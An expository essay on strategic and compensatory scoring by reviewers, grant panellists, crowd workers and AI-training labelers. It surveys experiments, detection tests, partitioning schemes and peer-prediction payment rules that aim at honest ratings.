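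In the second competition, Lane and colleagues asked evaluators to explain their decisions and sorted the answers into ten categories. One category covered wanting to be consistent with the other evaluators, but none covered wanting to offset their scores. An evaluator who had shifted a score to influence the combined result might not have told the organisers.

The experiment also makes it less likely that ICLR's rising scores came from herding alone. Its evaluators reacted more strongly to low scores than to high ones. If ICLR reviewers had done the same and nothing else had influenced them, more scores should have fallen than risen. The grant applicants, unlike ICLR's authors, had no chance to reply.

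### When the review and the score don't match

Reviewers' written comments may show what they really think. Louis, Vanleke and colleagues (2026), in *Rebuttals Move Peer-Review Scores, but Initial-Review Structure Bounds the Movement*, studied about 73,000 score histories from ICLR 2024 and 2025. They removed the scores from the first reviews and had a language model guess each score from the text. Reviewers later raised their scores 31.9% of the time when the text read as more positive than the actual score, and 8.3% of the time when it read as more negative.

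A mismatch like this could reveal a strategic score, though this is an inference from the study, which is about authors' replies. A reviewer who thinks a paper deserves a 5 but gives it a 1 has to justify the lower score. Inventing flaws takes work, and the authors may expose them. If she doesn't invent any, her written comments will still fit a 5.

Most mismatches probably have more innocent causes. Some reviewers write politely about papers they dislike, and a reviewer who thinks a paper deserves a 4 has to choose between 3 and 5. Errors in the guesses also create mismatches. An imperfect guess tends to fall closer to the average than the real score does, so the guess for a review that gave a 3 will often be higher than 3. Since reviewers who give low scores are also the most likely to raise them, part of the difference between 8.3% and 31.9% could come from low first scores alone.

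The direction of the later changes also counts against a strategic explanation. A reviewer who gave a low score to offset high ones would want to keep it low while the others stayed high. But the reviewers whose comments were kinder than their scores were the most willing to raise them, as one would expect of people who were undecided or had been a little harsh. Reviewers also gave their first scores before seeing the others, so they could compensate only for scores they expected.

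A better test would compare reviewers' scores with their comments after they have seen one another's scores. If a reviewer is compensating, then the higher the others' scores are, the further her score should fall below what her comments imply. Politeness and bad guesses wouldn't produce that pattern, and herding would produce the opposite one.

Even this test would work only if reviewers updated their comments along with their scores, and honest reviewers often change only the number. When ICLR reviewers raised their overall rating in 2025, 72% of them left all their other scores unchanged, including those for soundness and presentation. Many probably left their comments unchanged too. A determined strategist could also pass the test by writing a harsher review.

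A mismatch might still give a chair a reason to ask questions. Arous and colleagues showed their 27 chairs a mock-up of a tool that would rate reviews partly on whether the score fitted the comments. Eight were enthusiastic, but some worried that errors in the ratings would lead chairs to discount good reviews.

### Do reviewers say they do it?

There seems to be no survey or experiment in which conference reviewers say they raised or lowered a score to offset a colleague's. The closest evidence comes from Australian grant panels. In *‘Are you siding with a personality or the grant proposal?’*, Coveney, Herbert and colleagues (2017) interviewed 16 people who had taken part in two trial panels, one for basic science and one for public health. Most were senior academics, and they also talked about panels they had served on before.

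People from both panels talked about manipulating scores to counteract another member's score or to influence a grant's fate. The public health researchers sometimes described this rather neutrally, as a way to make the outcome fairer. It came up in most interviews with the basic scientists and often sounded more serious.

This shows that panellists know about the practice, but not how common it is. In the published quotations, no panellist reports having offset a colleague's score. One recalled chairs who told their panels to give a 7 to every grant they wanted funded and a 3 to the rest, so that their favourites would rank above other panels' grants. That is strategic rating, but it isn't a response to a colleague's score. Another only suspected that other panels gamed the scoring.

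The interviews contain clearer evidence of deference. Each grant had a spokesperson who had studied it closely, and one panellist said the others "bow to superior knowledge" when they score. In a separate survey, *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, 71% of reviewers called panel discussion very or extremely effective in influencing a grant's outcome. Persuasion, deference and offsetting could all contribute to that figure.

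Compensation seems more likely on panels than at ICLR. Panel members sit in the same room, hear each other's views before scores are final, and may know from earlier meetings who tends to be harsh. ICLR's reviewers are anonymous, and many don't come back after posting their review.

### Hiding scores from other reviewers

Gao and colleagues suggest never showing reviewers one another's reviews. Reviewers could still change their scores in response to the authors, and the chair would weigh any disagreement. At least one grant scheme, described in *Applicants as reviewers*, already keeps reviews separate and also drops each proposal's highest and lowest scores.

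As on review sites, this would curb both herding and compensation, but reviewers would no longer learn about a serious flaw that only one of them had found. A conference could avoid that problem by sharing the comments without the scores, although a reviewer can probably guess a colleague's score from the comments, much as the language model did.

Reviewers may also defend their first position more when they know others can see their reviews. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) suggests this possibility, but its randomised trial left out the social side of reviewing and so did not test it. The trial found no evidence that reviewers stick too closely to their first score, though the published version warns that the sample may have been too small.

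ICLR could test the effect of showing scores by hiding them on a random selection of papers. Disagreement should fall less on those papers than on the others if reviewers mostly herd, and more if they mostly compensate. Comparing 2026 with earlier years would be a poor substitute because ICLR changed its rating scale that year. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026) also reports that a software fault in November 2025 exposed who had reviewed which papers, and some reviewers may have changed their scores because authors could identify them.

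## Competitors who score one another

Many conference reviewers have their own papers under review at the same conference. When places are limited, a reviewer may gain from a rival paper's low score, whatever she thinks of the paper. Popov (2025), in *Tactical Refereeing and Signaling by Publishing*, models this problem in academic journals and finds that referees have tactical considerations even if none of them favours friends or repays favours.

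Using the median removes the reason to compensate, but a reviewer can still gain by marking down a rival. Suppose two reviewers give a paper 6 and 8 out of 10, and a third, whose own paper competes with it, thinks it deserves 7. If she reports 7, the median is 7. If she reports 0, the median falls to 6, and the mean would fall from 7 to 4.67. By the definition used for panels, 0 counts as her honest score, so researchers who study competitors instead ask whether a report is truthful, meaning that it matches what the reviewer thinks the work deserves.

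### The Art Exhibition Game

Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing created this conflict in a laboratory in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (2016). Balietti describes the set-up in *Does Competition Make Peer Review More Unfair?* (2016). The 144 participants drew images on a computer, submitted them to an exhibition of their choice, and scored three other people's images per round from 0 to 10. Artists and reviewers didn't know each other's identities. Images with high scores went on display and earned their artists money.

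Without competition, every displayed image earned a fixed reward, but in the competitive condition, the artists whose images were displayed split the reward. For example, if four artists split 12 dollars, each would earn 3 dollars. If the reviewers rejected one of the four images, the other three artists would earn 4 dollars each. Competition therefore gave reviewers who had submitted to the same exhibition a reason to give low scores.

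According to Balietti, many reviewers deliberately marked down these direct competitors. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2020), in *Catch Me if I Can*, point out that a reviewer who cares only about her own standing should go further and give the lowest possible score to everything she reviews, however good her own work is. Images still went on display under competition, so not all the participants can have done this.

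Reviewers also agreed less under competition. Balietti attributes this to reviewers marking down their rivals, which is plausible, since one rival's low score among several truthful ones widens the spread. But competition also led artists to make more varied and innovative images, and people may find it harder to agree about unusual work. So the fall in agreement would be weak evidence of strategic scoring on its own.

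To check the reviewers' decisions, the researchers collected 23,627 evaluations of the images from 620 people recruited online who had no stake in the game. By this measure, competition did not make the images significantly more creative, but it made the reviewers stricter. RealKM's *Brain power* (2016) reports a 20% rise in the rejection rate. The images on display were still no better on average, because reviewers rejected more good work as well as more bad work. One would expect this if they rejected some images because rivals had made them, rather than because the images were poor.

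Competing reviewers can still pick out good work. Balietti and Riedl (2021), in *Incentives, competition, and inequality in markets for creative production*, ran a large online experiment with three exhibitions. One offered a single large prize, another offered two medium prizes, and the third offered four small prizes. The exhibition with the large prize attracted many submissions and maintained high standards, even though the artists were reviewing one another.

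The incentive to mark down rivals is probably stronger in the original game than at a large conference. In the game, every artist on display earned more when reviewers rejected a rival. When a conference rejects one more paper, it frees a single place, and with thousands of submissions, that place will almost certainly go to someone other than the reviewer.

### How people rank their rivals

Reviewers who lower all their scores are fairly easy to catch, because an organiser can compare their scores with those of people with nothing at stake. But reviewers can hide the manipulation by lowering some scores and raising others. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore studied rankings, where every reviewer has to put something first and something last.

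Their game has 20 players, each with a different value from 1 to 20 that represents the quality of their work. Each player sees their own value and those of four others, and ranks those four. A Borda count then combines the rankings. In each ranking, a player gets one point for each player ranked below them, so the four get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points.

The researchers recruited 55 students from a graduate AI course at Carnegie Mellon University and told them to manipulate their rankings to finish as high as possible. In the first four rounds the students played against programs that ranked truthfully, and in the fifth they played against one another. After each of the first four rounds, they learned whether their ranking would do better on average than a random one. After the second round, they also got a hint about how the game worked.

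Suppose a player with a value of 15 sees players with values of 20, 16, 12 and 6. The truthful ranking is 20, 16, 12, 6. The table shows how each strategy would order them and what share of the students used it, leaving out those whose strategy the researchers couldn't identify.

| Strategy | Ranking, best first | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 6, 12, 16, 20 | 50% | 33% | 5% | 3% | 6% |
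| Distance | 6, 20, 12, 16 | 37% | 53% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| See-Saw | 6, 12, 16, 20 | 9% | 8% | 2% | 1% | – |
| Better-to-Bottom | 6, 12, 20, 16 | 2% | 4% | – | – | – |
| Worse-to-Bottom | 16, 20, 12, 6 | 2% | 2% | – | – | – |
| 2x-Distance | 20, 12, 16, 6 | – | – | – | – | 16% |
| Students left out | | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 18 |

A player using the Distance strategy ranks first the opponent whose value is furthest from their own, and last the one whose value is nearest. Here the player with 6 gets 3 points, which won't make him a threat, and the player with 16 gets none. Against truthful opponents, this improves a player's expected position, whatever their true position. Figure skating judges did something similar when they marked down their compatriots' close rivals.

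Reversing the true order brings no gain on average. It helps strong players, whose nearest rivals are also strong, but a weak player who reverses the order raises her nearest rivals' scores. See-Saw avoids this by reversing the order only for players in the top half. Half of the classified students began with Reverse, and by the fourth round nearly all had switched to Distance. They apparently needed practice to learn which rivals were worth hurting.

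In the fifth round, a few students worked out a reply to Distance, called 2x-Distance. If everyone ranks by distance, players with values near 1 or 20 rise, because they are far from most of the others, and players in the middle sink. A player's main rivals are then those who are about as far from their nearer end of the scale as the player is. The values 15 and 6 are both five steps from an end, so a player with 15 who uses 2x-Distance ranks the player with 6 last. Like the counter-exaggeration that Rausser and colleagues predict for committees, this responds to other people's strategies. Most students kept using the strategy that works against truthful opponents, although they knew that the others were manipulating too.

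Because the researchers told the students to manipulate their rankings, the experiment shows how people manipulate but not how often they would do so unprompted. Stelmakh and colleagues expected many students in real peer grading to rank truthfully for ethical reasons.

### A test for strategic ranking

Strategic reviewers have to consider their own work when they rank other people's, which truthful reviewers don't do. Stelmakh and colleagues base a statistical test on this difference.

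1. For each reviewer, take the final position of her own work. Subtract the average position it would have had if she had ranked her assigned works in random order and everyone else's rankings had stayed the same. If her work finished 7th and would have finished 7.6th on average, the result is −0.6. A negative number means that her ranking helped her.
2. Add up these numbers for all the reviewers.
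3. Shuffle the authorship, pretending that different reviewers wrote the works, but never crediting anyone with a work they reviewed. Keep the rankings as they are and calculate the total again. Repeat this, say, 100 times.
4. Compare the real total with the shuffled ones. If at most five of the 100 are as low as the real total, conclude at the 5% level that some reviewers ranked strategically.

The shuffling works because truthful reviewers would have given the same rankings if they had written different works, so their rankings should favour their real works no more than the works assigned to them in the shuffled versions. Stelmakh and colleagues prove that if nobody is strategic, the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever aggregation rule the organiser uses.

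The proof assumes that the organiser assigns works to reviewers at random, apart from avoiding conflicts of interest. Many courses do this, but conferences usually match papers to reviewers by expertise. The proof also assumes that truthful reviewers' errors and tastes are unrelated to their own work. This second assumption fails if students who write better homework are also better graders, but in simulations of that case false alarms stayed below 5%. It also fails if a researcher honestly prefers the kind of paper she writes herself, because her rankings then depend on her own work even though she isn't rating strategically.

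The test can also use impartial rankings, such as an instructor's. It then calculates how each reviewer's ranking would have affected her own position if everyone else had ranked impartially. To measure how often each version detected the manipulation, the researchers repeatedly drew 20 of the 55 students to fill the 20 roles and ran both versions on their rankings. The table shows the results.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
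|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With impartial rankings | 61% | 57% | 87% | 100% | 9% |
| Without them | 17% | 2% | 16% | 1% | 8% |

The test detects only manipulation that succeeds. In the first four rounds, students chose rankings that would beat truthful opponents. Many of these succeeded when measured against impartial rankings, but they often failed when measured against the rankings of other students who were also manipulating. Without impartial rankings, the test therefore missed almost all the manipulation in the fourth round, when nearly everyone was using Distance.

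The fifth round's low rates seem to come from an unlucky assignment of players. When the researchers simulated the same strategies under 1,000 other assignments, the version with impartial rankings did better. The version without those rankings remained much weaker, though an organiser could improve it by combining data from several years of a course.

An instructor who ranks all the homework herself has little need for the students' rankings, but she might do so once to test whether the class is manipulating them. The test can detect that some students manipulated their rankings, but not which ones. Stelmakh and colleagues consider this an advantage because it avoids personal accusations. They intend the test to help organisers decide whether to adopt a rule that stops reviewers from affecting their own results. Such rules can make the final ranking less accurate when reviewers are truthful,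 partly because reviewers may put in less effort.

### Keeping competitors apart

The most studied rule of this kind is partitioning. Organisers divide the participants into groups, let them score only works from other groups, and decide the results separately within each group. Suppose six students write essays for two prizes. A, B and C score the essays of D, E and F, and vice versa. If everyone scores truthfully, the average scores are as follows.

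| Group 1 | Average | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.7 | D | 8.0 |
| B | 8.3 | E | 6.0 |
| C | 5.0 | F | 7.0 |

If the prizes go to the best two essays overall, B and D win and A comes third. But A is one of D's three reviewers, who all think D's essay deserves an 8. If A gives it a 2, D's average falls to 6 and A wins the second prize.

Now suppose the teacher awards one prize in each group. B and D win again. If A gives D a 2, F wins the prize in group 2, but A still loses to B, whose essay she never scored. Her scores can't change how she ranks against B and C, so she has no selfish reason to mark anyone down. The separate prizes remove that reason, since A scored the same essays in both cases and could gain only when the groups competed with each other.

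With separate prizes, one of the two best essays wins nothing if both are in the same group. This matters less when the groups are large and similar in quality.

Partitioning can also prevent the most suitable reviewer from judging a paper. Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues (2022) measure this loss in suitability in *Strategyproofing Peer Assessment via Partitioning*, with the similarity scores that conferences use to match reviewers to papers. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how well a reviewer's expertise fits a paper. Conferences usually choose the assignment with the highest total similarity score.

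In the worst case, the loss is large. Imagine three researchers, each of whom reviews one paper. Only the first can judge the second's paper, only the second can judge the third's, and only the third can judge the first's. However an organiser splits them into two groups, at least two of them end up together, which rules out at least one of the three good matches. More generally, if each paper gets k reviews and each reviewer writes k, no method that uses two groups can guarantee more than this share of the highest possible total:

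(k + 1)/(2k + 1)

That is 67% for one review per paper and 57% for three.

Dhull and colleagues found much smaller losses when they tried several methods on data from ICLR 2018, simplified so that every reviewer had written exactly one paper. Splitting the reviewers at random lost less than 20% of the total similarity. With one review per paper, the best two-group method lost less than 1%.

The loss of fit between reviewers and papers is larger when papers have several authors and authors have several papers, because everyone linked by co-authorship has to be in the same group. With ICLR's real authorship and three reviews per paper, a careful split lost 11.7% and a random one lost 16.8%. Leaving out the 53 reviewers who had written more than three papers reduced the loss to 8.9%, because they had linked many papers together. The two groups then had almost equal numbers of papers and similar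 review scores, so judging them separately would probably have been fair. An 11.7% loss of fit does not necessarily make the reviews 11.7% worse.

Using more groups can avoid the loss altogether. In the simplified case, 2k + 1 groups always allow the best possible assignment, so seven groups are enough when each paper gets three reviews. But the conference would then make seven separate sets of decisions, with fewer papers to compare in each.

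### When a reviewer wants someone else to win

Dhull and colleagues call an assignment strategyproof if no reviewer can improve the result of their own work by changing the scores they give. This is narrower than the median's guarantee for single-peaked preferences because it covers only the result of the reviewer's own work.

Suppose A is a friend of F. Under partitioning, A can still give D a 2 so that F wins the prize. She could do the same if she wanted F's school of thought to succeed or disliked D. Partitioning doesn't stop compensation either. If A thought D's essay deserved a 6 and expected the other two reviewers to give it 8s, she could report a 2 to bring the average down to 6.

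Partitioning also doesn't prevent reviewers from trading favours. If F returns A's favour by giving B a 2, B's average falls to about 6 and A wins the prize in group 1. A and F then both have prizes, though neither would have won if everyone had scored truthfully. The guarantee doesn't cover this because it applies only to what one reviewer can gain while everyone else's scores stay the same.

Taking medians within each group would stop A from helping F on her own, since D's scores of 2, 8 and 8 still have a median of 8. But if B also gave D a 2, D's median would fall to 2 and F would win.

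## Crowd workers paid to be honest

Medians and separate groups deal with raters who want a particular result, but most crowd workers don't. People who rate texts or label pictures for a few cents an item, on sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, will probably never learn what their answers led to. They may still answer carelessly, and an organiser who can't check the answers may offer a bonus to workers whose answers match other workers' answers.

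This bonus gives a worker with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it. In the panel from the first example, one rater thinks a performance deserves a 6 and the other four average 8. Suppose she no longer cares about the result but earns 10 cents if she gives the most common score among the others. She thinks there is a 60% chance that this score is 8 and a 10% chance that it is 6. Reporting 8 earns her an average of 6 cents and reporting 6 earns her an average of 1 cent, so she reports 8.

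A compensating rater in her place would report 1, so the bonus moves her score in the opposite direction. The result looks like herding, although she may not have seen the other scores and needn't think they are right.

### Paying more for a rare match

Peer prediction is meant to fix the bonus by paying more for a match on a rare answer. Suppose workers label jokes offensive or fine, and they call 20% of jokes offensive. A worker who finds a joke offensive will suspect it is worse than most, so she raises her estimate of how many others will call it offensive from 20% to 30%. A worker who finds it fine lowers his estimate to 17.5%.

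The organiser compares each worker's answer with another randomly chosen worker's. If any match pays 10 cents, the worker who finds the joke offensive expects 3 cents for saying so and 7 cents for saying "fine". But suppose a match on "offensive" pays 30 cents and a match on "fine" still pays 10. The table shows what each worker can expect if the others are honest.

| Worker's opinion | Says "offensive" | Says "fine" |
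|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 30% × 30 = 9 cents | 70% × 10 = 7 cents |
| Fine | 17.5% × 30 = 5.25 cents | 82.5% × 10 = 8.25 cents |

Both workers now do best by giving their own opinion, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium.

In this example, the organiser must pay between about 2.3 and 4.7 times as much for a match on "offensive" as for a match on "fine". At five times as much, even workers who found the joke fine would call it offensive. In the original method (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), the organiser turns each answer into a forecast of another worker's answer and pays according to the forecast's accuracy. Carvalho, Dimitrov and Larson point out in *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) that this requires a record of past answers, which a new task doesn't have.

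Honesty is also not the only equilibrium. If everyone calls every joke offensive without reading it, each worker earns 30 cents every time, and anyone who says "fine" earns nothing. Honest workers earn 8.4 cents on average, less than the 10 cents each would earn if everyone always said "fine".

Another weakness is that honesty pays best only on average. The worker who finds the joke offensive has a 30% chance of earning 30 cents if she says so and a 70% chance of earning 10 cents if she lies. If she prefers the likelier bonus, she will lie. Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, therefore seek a stronger guarantee that, for any given amount, a worker is at least as likely to earn that much or more by being honest as by lying. They found that no existing method naturally provides this without strong assumptions, and they designed one that does for questions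 with two answers.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) looks for the same guarantee when people rank several items. In simulations using people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, the real rankings generally earned more than random ones. But the people who gave those rankings weren't being paid this way, so the simulations don't show how anyone would respond to the payments.

Workers' opinions also vary more than the two answers "offensive" and "fine" can express. A worker who finds the joke mildly offensive might expect only 22% of the others to call it offensive. She would earn 6.6 cents on average for answering "offensive" and 7.8 cents for answering "fine". If workers like her all say "fine", matches on "offensive" become rarer, which gives workers who are somewhat more offended a reason to say "fine" too. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash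 and Monroe, 2025) shows that when workers' impressions vary like this, most of the equilibria in the two-opinion theory disappear, and some of those that remain are unstable.

### The trick-or-treat experiment

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people settle on honesty or on blind agreement in *Trick or Treat*. They recruited players on Mechanical Turk and told them a story about children collecting sweets at Halloween. In each round, the group visits a house that is equally likely to be type A, where 20% of the sweets are M&M's, or type B, where 70% are. Each player secretly gets one sweet, either an M&M or a gummy bear, and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown can't check, but he pays each player according to how their claim compares with the others' claims.

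The same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of earlier claims. Each earned a dollar for taking part, plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round.

The first two payment rules compared each player's claim with one other player's. The other two used all the claims in a group of four, so the researchers could apply a method Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings proposed in 2009 to discourage blind agreement. Under the harshest version, a player who claimed M&M's earned $1.50 if two of the other three also claimed M&M's, but only $0.15 if all three did.

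| Payment rule | Pay if all make the same claim | Average pay if all are honest | Games ending in blind agreement | Games ending in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching on M&M's pays most | $1.50 or $1.20 | $0.91 | about 46%, on M&M's | 5% or fewer |
| Both matches pay the same | $1.50 | $0.98 | 36%, on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Breaking unanimity pays | $0.80 | $0.90 | under 5%, three against one | none |
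| Unanimity pays very little | $0.15 | $0.50 | under 2% | none |

Under the second rule, players had no financial reason to prefer one sweet to the other. Some said afterwards that they settled on gummy bears because they noticed these were more common (55% of all sweets).

The last two rules stopped most of the blind agreement but didn't make players honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players used a strategy close to guessing. Under the fourth, about a quarter of the players were always claiming M&M's by the end. Players under that rule earned $0.57 a round on average, slightly more than they would have if everyone had been honest.

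The researchers also paid some people a flat $0.90 a round, whatever they claimed. Two thirds of them were honest throughout. These people played alone and couldn't see anyone else's claims, so pay wasn't the only difference between them and the other players. Honesty was also unusually easy in this game, because players only had to look at a sweet. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be more useful when an honest answer takes much more effort than a strategic one.

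### Agreement bonuses for reviewers

A simple bonus for matching another rater's score can reward honesty if raters have no idea which score is common. Carvalho and colleagues use this idea to pay reviewers of scientific papers. In a simple case, a reviewer starts out thinking that each score from 0 to 4 is equally likely. If she thinks a paper deserves a 1, she puts the chance that another reviewer gives it a 1 at two in six, and the chance of each of the other scores at one in six. Honestly reporting a 1 then gives her the best chance of earning the bonus.

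This stops working if she knows that most papers get a 2. She might think a paper deserves a 0 but still believe another reviewer has a 2 in 11 chance of giving it a 0 and a 6 in 11 chance of giving it a 2. The full version of the method adjusts the payments for such expectations, but the organiser has to know them.

The method can also give reviewers credit for scoring close to one another. If four reviewers give 0, 0, 1 and 4, the simple version awards one point to each of the first two and nothing to the others. A version that takes distance into account awards 9.17 points to each of the first two, 8.42 to the third and 8.17 to the fourth. Carvalho and Larson (2013) suggest in *On a Reliable Peer-Review Process* that editors could blacklist reviewers who repeatedly earn low scores. This would penalize reviewers with honest but unusual views.

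Carvalho and colleagues tried their method on Mechanical Turk, where workers reviewed three short texts for grammar, clarity and relevance. Two were extracts from poems with misspellings added, and the third was a jumble of random words. Reviews were more accurate when workers had a direct incentive to be honest than when they had none.

This seems to conflict with the trick-or-treat result, but these workers had to read the texts, and the bonus may have made them read more carefully. They also had no reason to care how the texts were rated. The trial is therefore better evidence that agreement bonuses reduce carelessness than that they stop people from hiding their opinions.

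Carvalho and colleagues also combined the reviews by giving less weight to reviewers whose scores were far from the rest, and found this more accurate than a plain average. The adjustment is small in their example, where three reviewers give 0, 0 and 4 on one criterion and the result falls only from 1.33 to 1.29.

### Answers that are more common than expected

Organisers can also keep workers from profiting by agreeing blindly if they compare answers across tasks, an approach that *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) analyses. In a simple version, two workers each earn 10 cents if they agree about the same joke and lose 10 cents if their answers to two different jokes match. If both always say "fine", the gain and loss cancel and they earn nothing.

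A worker who finds a joke offensive expects 30% of the others to call it offensive, compared with 20% for a different joke. Saying "offensive" therefore earns her 1 cent on average. Saying "fine" costs her 1 cent on average, because she expects 70% of the others to say "fine" about this joke and 80% about another. She earns more by answering honestly, and the organiser doesn't need to know these percentages. But honest workers earn only 0.4 cents a joke on average, so the organiser may have to offer a much larger bonus to make them care.

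The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, needs only one question but asks workers for two things, their own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. A worker's score has two parts. The first is

log(actual share who gave her answer / predicted share)

where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The second part is a penalty that grows as her own prediction gets less accurate. If 30% of workers call a joke offensive and the predicted share was 20%, each of them gets log(30/20), or 0.41. If the predicted share for "fine" was 80%, each worker who said "fine" gets log(70/80), or −0.13.

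Honest answers earn more because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. The worker who finds the joke offensive expects 30% of the others to agree with her, but she knows that those who find it fine will predict a lower figure. She therefore expects "offensive" to be more common than people predict. As with peer prediction, this reasoning assumes that the others answer honestly.

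The advantage shrinks if everyone already knows how common each answer is, according to *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026). A review site that displays how many people gave each star rating would therefore be a poor place to use the serum. The paper uses the serum to train AI models, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction for the same purpose.

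Tests of the Bayesian truth serum have given mixed results. John, Loewenstein and Prelec found in 2012 that psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when a survey used it. Frank and colleagues found support for it in 2017 using coin flips and dice rolls, where researchers know how often each answer should occur if people are honest. A later replication in experimental philosophy found no significant effect on people's answers.

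Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, tested the serum on 877 people who answered questions about socially undesirable attitudes. One group received ordinary pay. In the other two groups, the half with the highest serum scores earned a bonus of up to £1, and one of these groups received the first part of it midway through to build trust. The serum groups admitted to fewer undesirable attitudes than the ordinary-pay group. Neville and Williams had expected them to admit to more, which they would have taken as a sign of honesty. Paying part of the bonus early made no significant difference.

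Organisers of surveys like this usually tell people that truthful answers score highest but don't explain the formula. The results may therefore reflect whether people believe this claim more than how they respond to the payments. The theory also assumes that payments are proportional to scores, which isn't true of a bonus for the top half. These problems make the test less informative about the theory, but an organiser using the serum in a survey would face them too.

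### A slider that takes time to move

Instead of paying for honest ratings, an organiser can make dishonest ones take longer. A US patent, *Rating device that imposes differential time costs to improve information quality* (2023), describes an online game in which players drove a car to collect coins worth a cent each. They had to take simulated ferry trips of 2 to 40 seconds and rated each trip from 0 to 100. The game lasted at most 15 minutes, so players who spent longer on a rating had less time to collect coins.

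One group could click anywhere on the scale. Five other groups had to hold down a button to move a slider, which started at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 depending on the group. Moving it further took longer, up to about three seconds. Each group had 40 players.

The ferries' speed explained about twice as much of the variation in ratings when the slider started at 50 or 75 as it did for the group that clicked. The other starting positions brought no significant improvement. Averaging about six ratings from the slider that started at 75 distinguished fast ferries from slow ones as well as averaging about 20 clicked ratings.

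The gain came from players using the scale more similarly. The slider doesn't seem to have made individual players better at telling fast ferries from slow ones, since each player's ratings followed the ferries' speed about equally well in all the groups. The gain was largest when the slider started near the average rating of 76.5. An organiser who didn't know roughly where ratings would fall could easily choose a worse starting point.

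A slower slider, on which extreme ratings took up to ten seconds, reduced the pile-up of ratings at the top of the scale but didn't improve accuracy further. In a second game, where most players thought their ratings affected or might affect the service, the slower slider was significantly more accurate than clicking.

People who want to change a result will put up with a delay. Dalton Conley, one of the researchers, says in a 2019 Princeton University article that "only highly motivated raters will provide extreme scores", and a compensating rater is likely to be highly motivated. Players in the ferry game had little reason to compensate, so the experiment doesn't show whether a slow slider would stop someone with a stronger reason.

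The patent also proposes giving more weight to ratings that took longer. This weighting improved accuracy in the game but could reduce accuracy with strategic raters. On a slider that starts at 75, an exaggerated 0 would count 15 times as much as an honest 80.

Paying people simply to give a rating may be safer, because it gives them no reason to choose one score over another. UC Davis' *People Who Contribute Least in Crowdsourcing Can Do the Most* reports that such rewards made ratings of a simulated ferry system more accurate.

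### When the result is worth more than the bonus

Peer prediction assumes that raters care about their answers only because the answers affect their pay. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* gives the example of someone who misreports a restaurant's quality because she wants to bring it more business. A payment rule can make her honest only if she would lose more in bonuses by lying than she would gain from the extra business.

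In the joke example, a worker who finds a joke offensive expects 9 cents for saying so and 7 cents for saying "fine", so lying costs her only 2 cents. Suppose she likes the comedian and would pay $5 to keep the joke on the site. If there is a 10% chance that her answer decides whether it stays, lying is worth 50 cents to her. To make honesty her better choice, the organiser would have to multiply the payments by more than 25, so that a match on "offensive" paid over $7.50 and a match on "fine" over $2.50. Honest workers would then earn more than $2.10 a joke on average, instead of 8.4 cents. The larger payments would also make blind agreement more tempting.

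The same comparison applies to compensatory rating. On the panel of five, reporting 1 instead of 6 moves the mean a full point closer to the rater's target. If a point is worth $10 to her, her expected bonus has to be at least $10 higher for an honest 6 than for a 1. In a crowd of 100, the same shift moves the mean by only 0.05 points, so a difference of 50 cents is enough. But if every rater has a similar stake, the organiser has to offer this difference to all of them, which totals $50 in both cases.

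Switching to a median would remove the compensating rater's gain, so even a small bonus for honesty could be enough. The switch wouldn't help with the comedian's fan, because she would keep the joke even if she alone decided.

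## What the people who label AI outputs know and want

Four groups of people supply the judgements that developers use to train or rank AI models: paid contractors, users who click thumbs up or down, voters on public leaderboards, and members of the public whom a company invites to help set a model's values. Few of these people are like the comedian's fan, who lies because she cares about the joke and thinks her answer might save it. The table shows roughly how far each group meets the four conditions for deliberate compensation.

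| | Sees or can guess others' labels | Knows the rule | Cares about the result | Carries weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Guesses, with difficulty | Rarely | Largely unknown | Some, if few people share the work |
| Users who click | No | No | Sometimes | Very little |
| Leaderboard voters | Sees the ranking | Yes | Some do | Little per vote, but can vote often |
| Invited public | Depends on the scheme | Depends on the scheme | Probably | Depends on the size of the group |

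No study seems to have observed labelers shifting their scores to offset other people's. This is only weak evidence that they don't, because it isn't clear that anyone has looked.

### Contractors

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) reviews AI companies' papers on how they chose and instructed their labelers. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, "to our preferences". They wrote the contractors' guidelines, answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. The same year, Anthropic's researchers let contractors interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. The researchers chose contractors mainly for how sophisticated their conversations with the model were and banned only a few for very poor work, though they also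 discussed hard cases with contractors on Slack. DeepMind asked its labelers about specific rules, such as whether a response offered financial advice.

Contractors therefore know the guidelines and have some idea of the researchers' tastes. They are unlikely to know the aggregation rule, because the researchers may never have chosen one. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that the usual way of fitting a reward model amounts to a Borda count.

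Guessing the other labels is hard as well. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives agreement rates of 76% for OpenAI's labelers and 63% for Anthropic's, where chance would give 50%. If every comparison were equally difficult, 63% agreement would mean that about three in four labelers preferred the same response. Someone in the minority could easily believe she was in the majority and see no need to offset the other labels.

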